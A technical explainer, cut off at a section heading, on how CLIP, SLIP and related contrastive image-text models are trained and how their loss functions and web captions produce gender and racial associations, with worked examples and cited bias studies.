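# How CLIP, SLIP and BLIP are trained on images and text, and where social biases enter

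## Image-text pretraining and the meaning of social bias

CLIP, SLIP and BLIP are machine-learning models that connect pictures with words. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, a group from UC Berkeley and Facebook AI Research released SLIP that December, and Salesforce Research published BLIP in 2022. All three learned mostly from pictures that people had posted online with text. The way people write about women, men, nurses and bosses follows patterns, and a model that learns from their captions can learn those patterns too.

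Each training example is an image-text pair, which consists of one image and the text found or written for it. On the web, that text is often alt text, the description attached to an image in a page's code, but it can also be a title. Nobody labels which images show a nurse, so an image is paired with the word "nurse" only if the word appears in the accompanying text. Pretraining is the long first stage of training on such general data, before the model is given a specific task.

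### How a model matches a photograph with a caption

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that can be treated as a direction in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point the same way, from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to -1 (opposite). Given a photograph of a woman in blue scrubs beside a hospital bed and the captions "a photo of a nurse", "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a patient", CLIP computes an embedding for the photograph and for each caption, then selects the caption with the highest similarity to the photograph.

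To turn similarities into probabilities, CLIP divides each one by a number called the temperature, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum over all the candidates:

p(caption k) = exp(s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s is the cosine similarity and T the temperature. In an invented example, the three similarities are 0.28 for nurse, 0.25 for doctor and 0.20 for patient. Training starts at a temperature of 0.07, which gives probabilities of 51%, 33% and 16%. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, did not let CLIP's temperature fall below 0.01. At that temperature, "nurse" gets 95%. If the picture instead shows a man in the same scrubs, and two of the similarities shift by 0.02, to 0.26 for nurse and 0.27 for doctor, the label changes to "doctor", which gets 73% at the low temperature.

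This procedure, called zero-shot classification, labels an image by choosing the most similar of several texts, without training on those labels. It works well. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that come with the test.

Whoever runs a classification, including a test for bias, chooses the captions and their wording, and both affect the answer. The probabilities always sum to one over the captions provided, so a caption such as "a photo of a criminal" gets some probability whenever it is included. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." beat the bare label by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, and that averaging over 80 different phrasings added another 3.5. Labels rarely appear on their own in the training text, and some are ambiguous ("crane" can mean a bird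 or a machine).

### The three models

CLIP learns to match images with texts through a contrastive loss, the score that training tries to improve. This loss rewards high similarity for true pairs and low similarity for mismatched ones. *SLIP* (Mu, Kirillov and colleagues, 2021) keeps this loss and adds one that uses images alone, which rewards the encoder for giving similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same picture. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) also keeps a contrastive loss, and adds a yes-or-no judgment on whether a text fits an image and a loss for writing captions word by word.

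| | CLIP | SLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | OpenAI | UC Berkeley, Facebook AI Research | Salesforce Research |
| Date | 2021 | December 2021 | 2022 |
| Training losses | Contrastive | Contrastive + image-only | Contrastive + matching + caption writing |
| Data source | Private collection from the public web | Flickr photos with English titles or descriptions | Web collections and two human-annotated sets |
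| Size | 400 million pairs | 15 million pairs | 14 or 129 million images |
| What it can do | Zero-shot classification, image search | The same | Image search, judging a match, writing captions, answering questions |

CLIP and SLIP can only rank texts they are given, while BLIP can also generate captions. For the hospital photograph, BLIP might generate "a woman standing next to a bed", which includes a gendered word that nobody supplied. BLIP's training set sizes are given as numbers of images because one image can have both its web text and a machine-written caption.

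The name "CLIP" refers to both OpenAI's released model and the method used to train it. Mu and colleagues trained their own CLIP models on the 15 million Flickr pairs, and the largest reached 40.4% on ImageNet, compared with 46.2% for SLIP on the same data. OpenAI's model, trained on much more data, reached 76.2%. A bias result for "CLIP" may therefore be about OpenAI's model or about another model trained by the same method on quite different images.

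### Contrastive encoders in 2026

CLIP, SLIP and BLIP all have newer rivals, but contrastive pretraining is still widely used, mostly to provide the visual encoder for a larger system. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a visual encoder turns the picture into embeddings and a language model uses them to produce text. Most such models start from a separately pretrained encoder, and SigLIP 2 is a common choice, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang et al., 2026). Google DeepMind released SigLIP 2 in February 2025, after training it on 40 billion examples with a variant of CLIP's loss that judges every image-text combination separately, plus a captioning loss and image-only losses (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025, *SigLIP 2*). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL starts from SigLIP 2's weights (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), and IBM's document-search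 model also uses a SigLIP 2 encoder (*Granite Embedding Vision R2*, 2026). Google's Gemma 3 uses an encoder from the original SigLIP, which stays frozen while the language model trains (*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, 2026). Meta's successors to CLIP include the Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP, whose second version, Meta CLIP 2, dates from 2025. The *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) tested the Perception Encoder, a CLIP-style model trained on about 2.3 billion pairs, and *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* used MetaCLIP's training method as its reference for a pretrained encoder.

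Some developers are moving away from ready-made encoders. Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 has no vision encoder, although the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a frozen one for every other size. Qwen moved in the opposite direction, replacing Qwen2.5-VL's in-house encoder with SigLIP 2 in Qwen3-VL, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). It is unclear whether encoders will last. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) extrapolate from smaller runs that models without an encoder catch up at around 10^22 arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model takes. Brown and colleagues trained with somewhat more compute than that and still found encoder-free models behind at answering questions about images.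 However, they scored answers, whereas Chen and colleagues measured validation loss, the model's error at predicting text it had not trained on.

### Four things that go by the name of bias

In the broad sense, a model has a social bias when it treats social groups in systematically different ways. This bias can take several forms, which can occur separately.

*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives exact definitions for two of them. Representation imbalance is the largest gap between a group's share of the data and a target share. If the target is 50% and 80% of the pictures show men, the imbalance is 0.3. Association bias is the largest difference, across all groups and labels, between how often a label occurs inside a group and how often it occurs outside it.

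Neither imbalance nor association implies the other. Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, and 90 of the women and 10 of the men are nurses. The genders are balanced, but 18% of the women are nurses compared with 2% of the men, an association of 0.16. If the dataset instead has 800 pictures of men and 200 of women, and a tenth of each group are nurses, the imbalance is 0.3 and the association is zero. Collecting more pictures of women will therefore not by itself weaken the association between women and nursing.

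The same definitions apply to a model's output, except that "representation bias" here means a tendency to favour one group when the image gives no evidence about any. Tschannen and colleagues measured it on images of random objects. One size of the original SigLIP scored 35.5%, meaning that it matched about 85% of these images with "men" rather than "women". SigLIP 2 at the same size scored 7.3%. They had filtered its training data to reduce bias, but had also changed the losses and the language mix, so the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

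A model can also make more mistakes for some groups than for others, and reducing another bias does not necessarily fix this. SigLIP 2 cut gender skew on random objects by four fifths compared with its predecessor. On Dollar Street, a set of photographs that can be broken down by household income, its overall zero-shot accuracy was 55.2%, up from 52.1%, but Tschannen and colleagues found very small benefits or none when they broke the results down by income.

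Whether a model's social bias causes harm depends on the application. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that CLIP associates ties, cars and tools with men, which may never matter in a program that sorts holiday photos. A picture library that returns forty women and no men for "nurse" can cause harm, because its users illustrate newspapers and schoolbooks. A measured association is a reason to expect harm in some applications, but showing that the harm occurs requires studying the application itself.

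Some associations are correct. "Mother" should lie closer to pictures of women than "father" does, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that a model with no information about gender could not distinguish the two words. People disagree about words like "nurse", whose meaning does not include gender.

### Perceived gender and race

All of these measurements of people need a group label for each person pictured, but web pictures rarely come with the person's own statement of their gender or race. Annotators or automatic classifiers therefore assign the label from appearance, and careful authors write "perceived gender" and "perceived race". Alabdulmohsin and colleagues inferred perceived gender for their training data from the image and from the text separately. For testing, they used three public photo sets annotated for perceived gender.

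Such a label can differ from what the person would say, and the measurement doesn't show how often it does. Gender labels usually have only two values, which excludes non-binary people. Race categories vary between countries and periods. The usual alternative, a skin-tone scale, measures colour but not ancestry or identity. Selecting images adds further distortion. For one of their test sets, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues kept only images showing a single perceived gender, which excludes every picture of men and women working together. Labelling with a classifier also risks circularity, because a classifier that uses scrubs as evidence of "woman" will build the link between women and nursing into the labels.

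Perceived labels are still reasonable for studying stereotypes, because stereotypes attach to how someone looks to others and an image encoder processes only appearance. These labels are poor for counting people by their actual identity. In this research, a result about "women" is about pictures that a person or program classified as showing women.

### Biased compared with what?

Calling a share too high or too low requires a baseline, and researchers disagree on the right one. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave the target open in their definition because it depends on context. But when a picture holds no evidence about gender, they say the model should favor neither gender, which means equal shares. The choice is harder for occupations, and the clearest illustrations come from programs that generate images or text.

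Sometimes it makes no difference whether the standard is census figures or equal shares. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared generated pictures of occupations with US workforce figures. Women are 48% of scientists in the workforce figures but 1–18% in the pictures, which is far too low by either standard. For cleaners, the pictures show 8–20% women, compared with 46% in one official category and 29% in the neighbouring category of janitors. Women are underrepresented in the pictures either way, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which category is used.

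In occupations where most workers are women, the baselines can give opposite results. If an occupation is 90% women and the images show 75%, women are underrepresented relative to the workforce but overrepresented relative to equal shares. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared 365 occupations with US figures and counted a bias as amplified when the majority's share was larger in the images. Stable Diffusion models more often reduced female majorities than amplified them. The baseline also depends on the country, so *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) used both US and global labour data for its 75 professions. It found that image generators exaggerated men's share of male-stereotyped jobs and roughly matched the statistics for female-stereotyped ones.

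The case for census shares is that they distinguish a model that reflects the world from one that exaggerates it. But even an accurate reflection can be unwanted. If nine in ten nurses are women, a model that uses that fact when a photograph is unclear will be right more often on average, but the nurses it fails to recognise will mostly be men. Someone searching for pictures of nurses hasn't asked for typical ones. Equal shares avoid this problem and need no statistics, but they treat some accurate knowledge as a fault.

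The remaining possible baseline is human judgment. *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2024) compared how five language models assign gender to occupations with people's perceptions, US labour statistics and an even split. GPT-4o came closest to human perception. It is unclear whether this is a good result, since people's perceptions contain stereotypes. The problem is worse for a word like "trustworthy". No census measures trustworthiness, so the choice is between equal association and the opinions of raters, who may hold the stereotype being tested.

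## CLIP: the contrastive loss and the associations it learns

CLIP is trained only to match each image in a batch with its caption, so it learns to associate a group with a word only where that helps the matching. The strength of the association depends mostly on the captions, but also on the loss and the other pairs in the batch.

### One training step

A batch contains N image-text pairs. The training program then does the following:

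1. The two encoders turn the images and texts into lists of numbers.
2. A linear projection, which is multiplication by a learned table of numbers, brings both kinds of list to the same length.
3. The program normalises each list, rescaling it to length one. Multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding up the results then gives their cosine similarity.
4. It computes the similarity of every image with every text, which fills an N by N table. The true pairs lie on the diagonal and every other cell is a mismatch.
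5. It divides every cell by the temperature.
6. It turns each row into probabilities and takes the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct text. It does the same down each column, where one text has to pick out its image, and averages everything.

With s_ik for the similarity of image i and text k, and T for the temperature, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ ln( exp(s_ii/T) / Σ_k exp(s_ik/T) ) + ln( exp(s_ii/T) / Σ_k exp(s_ki/T) ) ]

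The first logarithm is for the rows and the second for the columns. The program then slightly adjusts both encoders, both projections and the temperature to lower L.

Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each table has about a billion cells and each image has 32,767 mismatches. Random guessing would give a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4. The temperature starts at 0.07, and their code stores its inverse as a multiplier on the similarities. They capped this multiplier at 100, which keeps the temperature at or above 0.01, because training was unstable otherwise. They trained on the 400 million pairs 32 times, for about 390,000 steps. Both encoders started from random weights, so neither brought in associations from earlier training.

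For example, in a row with three texts, a photograph might have a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 with captions from two other pairs. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.1 gives 3, 2 and 1, and their exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss for this row is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41.

Training pushes the true pair's similarity up and each mismatched pair's similarity down. The strength of each push is the rate at which the loss falls as the similarity moves in that direction. It is (1 − p)/T for the true pair and p/T for a mismatch, where p is the pair's probability and T is the temperature.

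| Caption | Similarity | Probability, T = 0.1 | Push, T = 0.1 | Probability, T = 0.01 | Push, T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.30 | 0.67 | up 3.35 | 0.99995 | up 0.005 |
| Mismatch | 0.20 | 0.24 | down 2.45 | 0.00005 | down 0.005 |
| Mismatch | 0.10 | 0.09 | down 0.90 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the model learns almost nothing more from this row. If the true caption had scored 0.20 and a wrong one 0.30, the loss would be 1.41 at the higher temperature and 10.0 at the lower one. At the lower temperature, the true pair would get an upward push of 100, and the highest-scoring wrong caption would get nearly all of the downward push.

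A low temperature therefore concentrates training on captions that score close to the correct one. For a photograph of a woman in scrubs, captions about cars stop mattering early in training, leaving captions about other people in hospitals. The loss then depends on small visible differences between people, and gender could easily be one of them. That last step is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

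### Why matching instead of writing captions

Radford and colleagues first tried to train a model that predicts each caption word by word. Its language model had 63 million parameters and used twice as much computation as the image encoder. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words the text contained, not their order. Replacing that simpler prediction with contrastive matching made learning another four times faster, or about twelve times faster than full caption prediction.

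According to the CLIP paper, the text that accompanies images online varies so much, from descriptions to comments and loosely related remarks, that predicting its exact words is very hard. Picking the right text out of a batch is easier.

Training the model to match captions rather than write them also affects what it learns. A model that writes captions has to learn common words and phrasings even if they occur with every kind of picture. These don't help with matching, because they fit the mismatched pairs equally well. A word helps if it is more common with some pictures than with others, as "boss" may be with pictures of men.

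### What the ideal solution learns

In each training step, a text is the correct match for one image and a mismatch for the other 32,767. Training therefore raises the score of an image-text pair according to how often the two really occur together, and lowers it according to how common each is by itself. The ideal score balances these two effects. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) gives the derivation and introduced the loss, under the name InfoNCE, for speech, images, text and reinforcement learning. CLIP applies the loss both from image to text and from text to image.

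Take an image x and N candidate texts. One text came from p(y|x), the distribution of texts that accompany this image, and the rest came from p(y), the distribution of texts in general. If text i is the true one, the probability of seeing these candidates is p(y_i|x) multiplied by p(y) for each of the others. Comparing that product across all N possibilities gives

P(text i is the true one) = [ p(y_i|x) / p(y_i) ] / Σ_k [ p(y_k|x) / p(y_k) ]

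Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the correct ones. CLIP's row probabilities have the same form, with exp(s/T) in place of the ratio, so the ideal exp(s/T) is proportional to p(y|x)/p(y). Taking logarithms:

s/T = ln[ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] + constant

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. The number of candidates no longer appears.

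Adding the same amount to every score in an image's row doesn't change that row's probabilities, so the row half of the loss alone would leave a different constant for each image. Comparing a man's photograph with a woman's on the same text would then be meaningless. The column half of the loss prevents the constant from varying between images. The optimum of CLIP's two-way loss is pointwise mutual information plus a single constant (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024, *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*).

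Suppose that "boss" occurs in 12% of the captions of men and 3% of the captions of women, and that the encoder can detect only gender. The score is ln(0.12/p(boss)) for men and ln(0.03/p(boss)) for women, where p(boss) is the overall frequency of "boss". The difference between the scores is ln(0.12/0.03) = ln 4, or about 1.39, because p(boss) cancels.

| Pictures | Captions with "boss" | Score, men | Score, women | Gap |
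|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 men, 200 women | 10.2% | 0.16 | −1.22 | 1.39 |
| 500 men, 500 women | 7.5% | 0.47 | −0.92 | 1.39 |
| 200 men, 800 women | 4.8% | 0.92 | −0.47 | 1.39 |

The gap depends on how people caption each group, not on how many pictures of each group there are. But group size does raise or lower both scores together, and in zero-shot classification this shift can change which text scores highest.

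At a temperature of 0.01, a score difference of 1.39 is a cosine similarity difference of only 0.014. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2021) compared CLIP's similarity between an occupation's name and pictures of men and women in that occupation. The average absolute difference over 100 occupations was 0.011. If the ideal held exactly and the temperature were 0.01, that would correspond to captions naming the occupation about three times as often for one gender as for the other.

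Some measurements agree with the derivation. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) found that counts of how often gender in the images occurs with particular words in the text linearly predict 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP models trained on the public LAION-400M collection. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) found that CLIP did not always match a group's pictures to their captions more accurately when there were more samples of that group.

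Researchers have also used the InfoNCE loss to estimate total mutual information, which is the average of the pointwise values over true pairs. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) showed that this estimate does not converge on the correct total. The proposed correction determines the unknown constant but does not improve the learned embeddings. The "boss" gap is unaffected because it is a difference between scores, so the constant cancels.

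### Where real models depart from the ideal

CLIP's embeddings have too few dimensions to reproduce the ideal scores exactly. If each embedding has d numbers, every row of the similarity table is a weighted sum of at most d basic rows, plus one more for the added constant. A table of pointwise mutual information for hundreds of millions of varied pairs could need far more basic rows. Uesaka and colleagues conclude that an exact fit is infeasible because it would take more dimensions than there are distinct instances in the data.

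They also show that if no score is off by more than Δ, a classifier's loss increases by at most 2Δ. A difference between groups can likewise be off by up to 2Δ. With errors of up to 0.5 per score, the "boss" gap of 1.39 could become anything from 0.39 to 2.39, equivalent to captions that favour men by a factor of 1.5 to 11. Limited capacity can therefore shrink or exaggerate an association, and the derivation doesn't determine which.

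Uesaka and colleagues loosened the capacity limit by letting each encoder output a weighted set of points instead of a single embedding. They trained both versions on Conceptual Captions, a public set of image-text pairs from the web. With a simple classifier on top, the weighted sets raised average accuracy over 13 tests from 67.0% to 69.0% after training on 3 million pairs, and from 77.9% to 79.1% after 12 million. The limit evidently reduces accuracy, but the tests did not measure social bias.

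An encoder with limited capacity also has to represent some facts about an image more strongly than others, and it is hard to predict which. *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick, 2022) tested CLIP on photographs with two correct labels, such as an object and an action. Most image embeddings were much closer to one label than to the other, and sometimes the closer label named a minor object in a picture of an obvious action. The labels did not include social groups, but the same may well happen with labels for a person's occupation and gender.

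Rare groups are a separate problem. Group size matters for them because a small number of pictures gives an unreliable estimate of how often captions use a word for the group. If a group has only 20 pictures and the underlying rate of "boss" is 3%, there is a 54% chance that none of the group's captions contains the word. The encoder then has to extrapolate from similar-looking pictures, most of which show other groups.

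CLIP is less affected by uneven data than ordinary supervised classifiers are, according to *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024). The main reason it gives is that CLIP chooses from a different set of candidates in each batch, whereas an ordinary classifier always chooses from the full list of categories, including the most common ones. The study reproduced the benefit by giving a classifier a random subset of its categories at each training step. It also found that more data reduced the harm from imbalance but did not eliminate it.

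The ideal score does not depend on the number of mismatches, but actual training does. A word that occurs in one caption in 10,000 appears about three times in a batch of 32,768, so a rare combination of words is seldom in the same batch as the examples most similar to it. The loss also treats some valid pairs as errors. For example, two photographs of football matches can have interchangeable captions, but swapping them counts as a mismatch.

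Training may also stop before the model has learned everything in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that models trained for longer on unaltered data associated occupations more strongly with gender. They suggest that longer training lets a model reflect the data's biases more fully, as expected if the scores approach the ideal gradually.

The "boss" example is also simplified because an image encoder processes the whole photograph. If "boss" appears mostly in captions for people in suits, and men in the pictures wear suits more often than women do, part of the average gap in "boss" scores between men and women will come from clothing. A woman in a suit might then score higher than a man in overalls.

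### What captions leave out

People writing captions leave out what they expect readers to see in the picture or guess. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) call this reporting bias in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, and give the example that people are more likely to caption a photo "At the game today!" than to count the 37 people in it. They studied this bias for counting, negation, and relations in space and time. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a public set of two billion image-text pairs from the web, describe a spatial relation visible in the image. Models trained on such data did poorly on spatial questions, and neither bigger models nor more data fixed this, because a larger collection of captions omits the same things.

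Image descriptions show a similar pattern for race. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports that people who described photographs for the Flickr30K dataset wrote "asian" or "black" much more often than "white" or "caucasian". Dutch and German describers mentioned that someone was white almost only to contrast them with another person in the picture. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found a similar difference in machine-written descriptions, which often used "Black" or "African-American" for Black people but did not use "white" or "Caucasian" for white people.

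Linguists use "unmarked" for the default form, which people don't need to state. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) used this idea to explain why CLIP ranked "a photo of a person" above every race label for 47.9% of white faces, a far higher share than for any other group. The explanation is plausible, but the ideal score shows it is incomplete.

Take an invented dataset in which 80% of the people pictured are white and 20% are Black. Captions of white people say "person" without a race 90% of the time and "white person" 2% of the time. Captions of Black people say "person" 60% of the time and "Black person" 30% of the time. The remaining captions use other words. The ideal scores, leaving out the shared constant, are:

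| Text | Picture of a white person | Picture of a Black person |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 0.07 | −0.34 |
| The matching race label | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Lead of the race label | 0.15 | 1.95 |

The omission ties "person" to white people, whose pictures score 0.41 higher on that word. But "white person" still scores higher than "person" on pictures of white people. This happens whenever captions use "white person" only for white people, even if they rarely use it, because the score divides by how common the text is. If trained CLIP scores "person" higher for nearly half of white faces, its scores must differ from the ideal ones.

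The departure could be small, because a lead of 0.15 is only 0.0015 in cosine similarity at a temperature of 0.01, and a slight error can reverse it. The lead of 1.95 for Black people is 13 times larger. The word "white" may add to the error, since it usually describes things rather than people. Kamath and colleagues found "white" in 3% of LAION-2B captions and count it among the colour words that models learn easily.

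The narrow lead comes from group size as well as omission. Suppose that captions of both groups said "person" 60% of the time and named race 30% of the time. The leads would then be 0.22 for white people and 1.61 for Black people, because white people are the majority. With equal group sizes and the original captions, they would be 0.51 and 0.92. In this example, the majority's size narrows the lead more than omission does. A measured default to "person" is therefore weak evidence of omission unless the researcher also knows how many people of each group appear in the training data.

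A direct test would retrain CLIP after adding race words to the captions or removing them. Wolfe and Caliskan instead examined an already trained model and inferred the cause from linguistic theory. In the closest experiment, Kamath and colleagues showed that different instructions to annotators produced two to three times as many mentions of counts and spatial relations for the same images. Fine-tuning on captions written to include the missing information then improved the models' reasoning. So changing what captions mention can change what a model learns, although Kamath and colleagues did not vary mentions of race.

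### Which mismatches are in the batch

A visible cue lowers the loss only if it helps to separate the true pair from the mismatches. For a photograph captioned "a woman repairing a bicycle", recognising the bicycle is enough if no other caption in the batch mentions one. If another caption reads "a man repairing a bicycle", only gender separates the two, and at a low temperature that caption can account for most of the gradient from the mismatches. If everyone in the batch were a woman, gender would not help to separate the pairs.

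An experiment on speech by van den Oord and colleagues shows how much the choice of mismatches can matter. They trained a model to tell which of several snippets of sound continued a recording, then tested how accurately its embeddings could be used to identify 41 speech sounds. Accuracy was 57.3% when the mismatches came from other recordings by a mix of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. The likely reason is that the model can use a difference in voice to rule out a mismatch, so it can rely less on the speech sounds themselves.

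*Conditional Contrastive Learning for Improving Fairness in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) uses this effect to remove sensitive information from image-only models. It draws the mismatches from examples that share the sensitive attribute, so a woman's picture is contrasted only with pictures of other women. As *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (2022) explains, gender then can't help the model identify the true pair, so training doesn't reward using it. In the "boss" example, men's 12% would be compared with the 12% typical of men, and women's 3% with the 3% typical of women. Both ratios would be 1, so the loss would no longer reward a gap between men and women, but it would also stop rewarding the difference between "mother" and "father".

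Wang and colleagues tested a milder version for image-text models. They retrained SCAN, a 2018 image-search model whose loss requires the true pair to score higher than a mismatched pair by a fixed margin. When a caption did not mention gender, they chose the mismatched image from the pictures of men or the pictures of women with equal probability. For each gender-neutral query, they took the ten highest-ranked images, subtracted the number showing only women from the number showing only men, and divided by the sum of the two. They averaged the results over queries to get the bias score.

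On Flickr30K, the bias score fell from 0.396 to 0.354, or from about 70% men to 68%. The share of queries that ranked the correct image first also fell, from 41.4% to 35.8%. On 1,000 test images from COCO, another captioned photo set, the bias score fell from 0.251 to 0.235, while the share ranked first rose from 47.7% to 49.7%. These results used a compromise weight of 40% for the balanced mismatches in the search half of the loss. At full weight on Flickr30K, the bias score fell by 22.5%, and the share of queries with the correct image in the top ten fell by 10.9%.

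Choosing different mismatches reduced the bias, but more than three quarters of it remained even at full weight. The unchanged true pairs still carried any associations in their captions. It is unclear how far the result applies to CLIP, because CLIP uses a different loss and compares each image with thousands of mismatches at once instead of one or a few.

### The sigmoid loss

SigLIP, the CLIP variant from Google DeepMind, replaces the competition within rows and columns with a separate yes-or-no judgment on every cell of the table. For an image and text with similarity s, the probability of a match in Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, is

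p(match) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t·s + b)))

Here t is a learned multiplier, the inverse of the temperature, and b is a learned offset. The loss adds up −ln p(match) for the true pairs and −ln(1 − p(match)) for the mismatches, then divides by N. There are N − 1 mismatches for every true pair, so without an offset they would dominate the first training steps. Zhai and colleagues therefore start with t at 10 and b at −10, which gives a pair with zero similarity an initial match probability of about 1 in 22,000.

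In CLIP's loss, the pushes within a row sum to zero. In the worked example, the push of 3.35 is balanced by opposite pushes of 2.45 and 0.90. With the sigmoid loss, the push on each pair depends only on that pair's similarity, regardless of what else is in the batch.

The ideal solution is nevertheless almost the same. Among the N² cells, N come from real pairs and N(N − 1) from random combinations. The correct odds of a match are therefore p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)), divided by N − 1. In logarithms:

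t·s + b = ln[ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] − ln(N − 1)

This is again pointwise mutual information, but with a fixed constant. For a batch of 32,768, the constant is −10.4, close to the starting offset. The gap between men and women for "boss" is still ln 4, so the ideal case gives no reason to expect SigLIP to learn weaker associations. Any difference would have to come from how the two losses depart from the ideal.

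Zhai and colleagues trained models with the sigmoid loss and with CLIP's softmax loss on the same English image-text pairs from Google's WebLI collection, using encoders of the same size. The sigmoid version was more accurate in batches smaller than about 32,000 and performed best at that size. The softmax version needed batches of about 98,000 to reach its best result, which was still no better than the sigmoid version's. The comparison held the data fixed but measured only accuracy.

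Switching from softmax to sigmoid also affects how to interpret a trained model's output. CLIP's softmax divides the probability among the candidate labels, so a label such as "criminal" always receives some, whereas a sigmoid can give every label a probability near zero. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026), an audit of how such models value works in the Metropolitan Museum's collections, notes that softmax results depend on the temperature and the number of candidate labels. It says sigmoid scores should avoid these distortions, but leaves testing SigLIP to future work.

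No published study seems to have trained the same encoders on the same data with softmax and sigmoid losses and then compared their social biases. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used SigLIP to check whether balancing the data hurts accuracy. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) compared many encoders by model size, architecture, dataset and dataset size, but not by loss. There is some evidence from image-only models that the type of loss can matter: *A study on the distribution of social biases* (2022) found more biases in models trained with contrastive losses than in models trained on geometric or clustering tasks. It hypothesizes that the contrastive loss is the cause, but does not address the choice between softmax and sigmoid.

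## SLIP: adding an image-only loss

SLIP keeps CLIP's loss and adds a second one that trains the image encoder to match two altered copies of the same picture. This second loss uses no text, but it affects which people and scenes have similar embeddings.

### The added branch

For a batch of N image-text pairs, the training program does the following:

1. It makes three versions of each image. The first, for the text loss, is a crop that keeps between 50% and 100% of the picture. The other two, called views, each get their own random crop, flip, colour change (sometimes to grey) and blur.
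2. All three versions pass through the same image encoder.
3. A linear projection turns the encoder's output for the first version into 512 numbers, which the program compares with the texts. A separate three-layer network turns the output for each view into 256 numbers.
4. The program computes CLIP's loss from the first versions and the texts.
5. It computes the image-only loss from the views. This loss comes from SimCLR, a 2020 method for training on images without labels.
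6. It adds the two losses and adjusts the model to lower the total.

SimCLR's loss has the same form as CLIP's. For a view a whose partner is a′, with s for cosine similarity and τ for a separate temperature, it is

ℓ(a) = −ln [ exp(s_aa′/τ) / Σ_{b≠a} exp(s_ab/τ) ]

The program averages this over all 2N views, and the total is

L_SLIP = L_CLIP + c · L_SimCLR

Mu and colleagues found that c = 1 worked well. Their batches of 4,096 pairs contain 8,192 views, so each view has one partner and 8,190 mismatches. The extra views increase training time on 64 graphics processors from CLIP's 22.3 hours to 30.5. Using the finished model takes no more computation than using CLIP.

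### What the extra loss gains

In 2021, Mu and colleagues trained the same image encoder with each loss alone and with both, for 25 passes over the 15 million Flickr pairs. The encoder was ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer with 86 million parameters that divides each picture into 16-pixel squares. The ImageNet results were:

| Training loss | Zero-shot | Linear | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 37.6% | 66.5% | 80.5% |
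| SimCLR only | Not possible | 64.0% | 82.5% |
| Both (SLIP) | 42.8% | 72.1% | 82.6% |

"Linear" means training a simple classifier on the encoder's output while the encoder stays fixed, and "fine-tuned" means retraining the encoder too. Another table in the paper swaps the linear figures for CLIP and SLIP, apparently by mistake. The comparison is close but not perfect, because Mu and colleagues also penalized large parameters more strongly for CLIP than for SLIP.

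Altering the pictures does not by itself explain the gain. When Mu and colleagues trained CLIP with the colour changes and blur but without the extra loss, zero-shot accuracy was 38.4%. Adding the crops and flips lowered it to 36.3%, below CLIP with none of these changes. Training with SimCLR first and CLIP afterwards gave 41.1%, and replacing SimCLR in SLIP with other image-only methods gave between 39.1% and 41.8%.

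SLIP also tests the image-only loss on 15 million images that were not in the captioned set. Zero-shot accuracy was 42.7%, practically the same as with shared images, so the two losses don't need to use the same images. Because the second set doesn't need captions, a developer could choose its images to balance social groups or settings, though whether that would reduce bias is unknown.

### How a loss without words can affect bias

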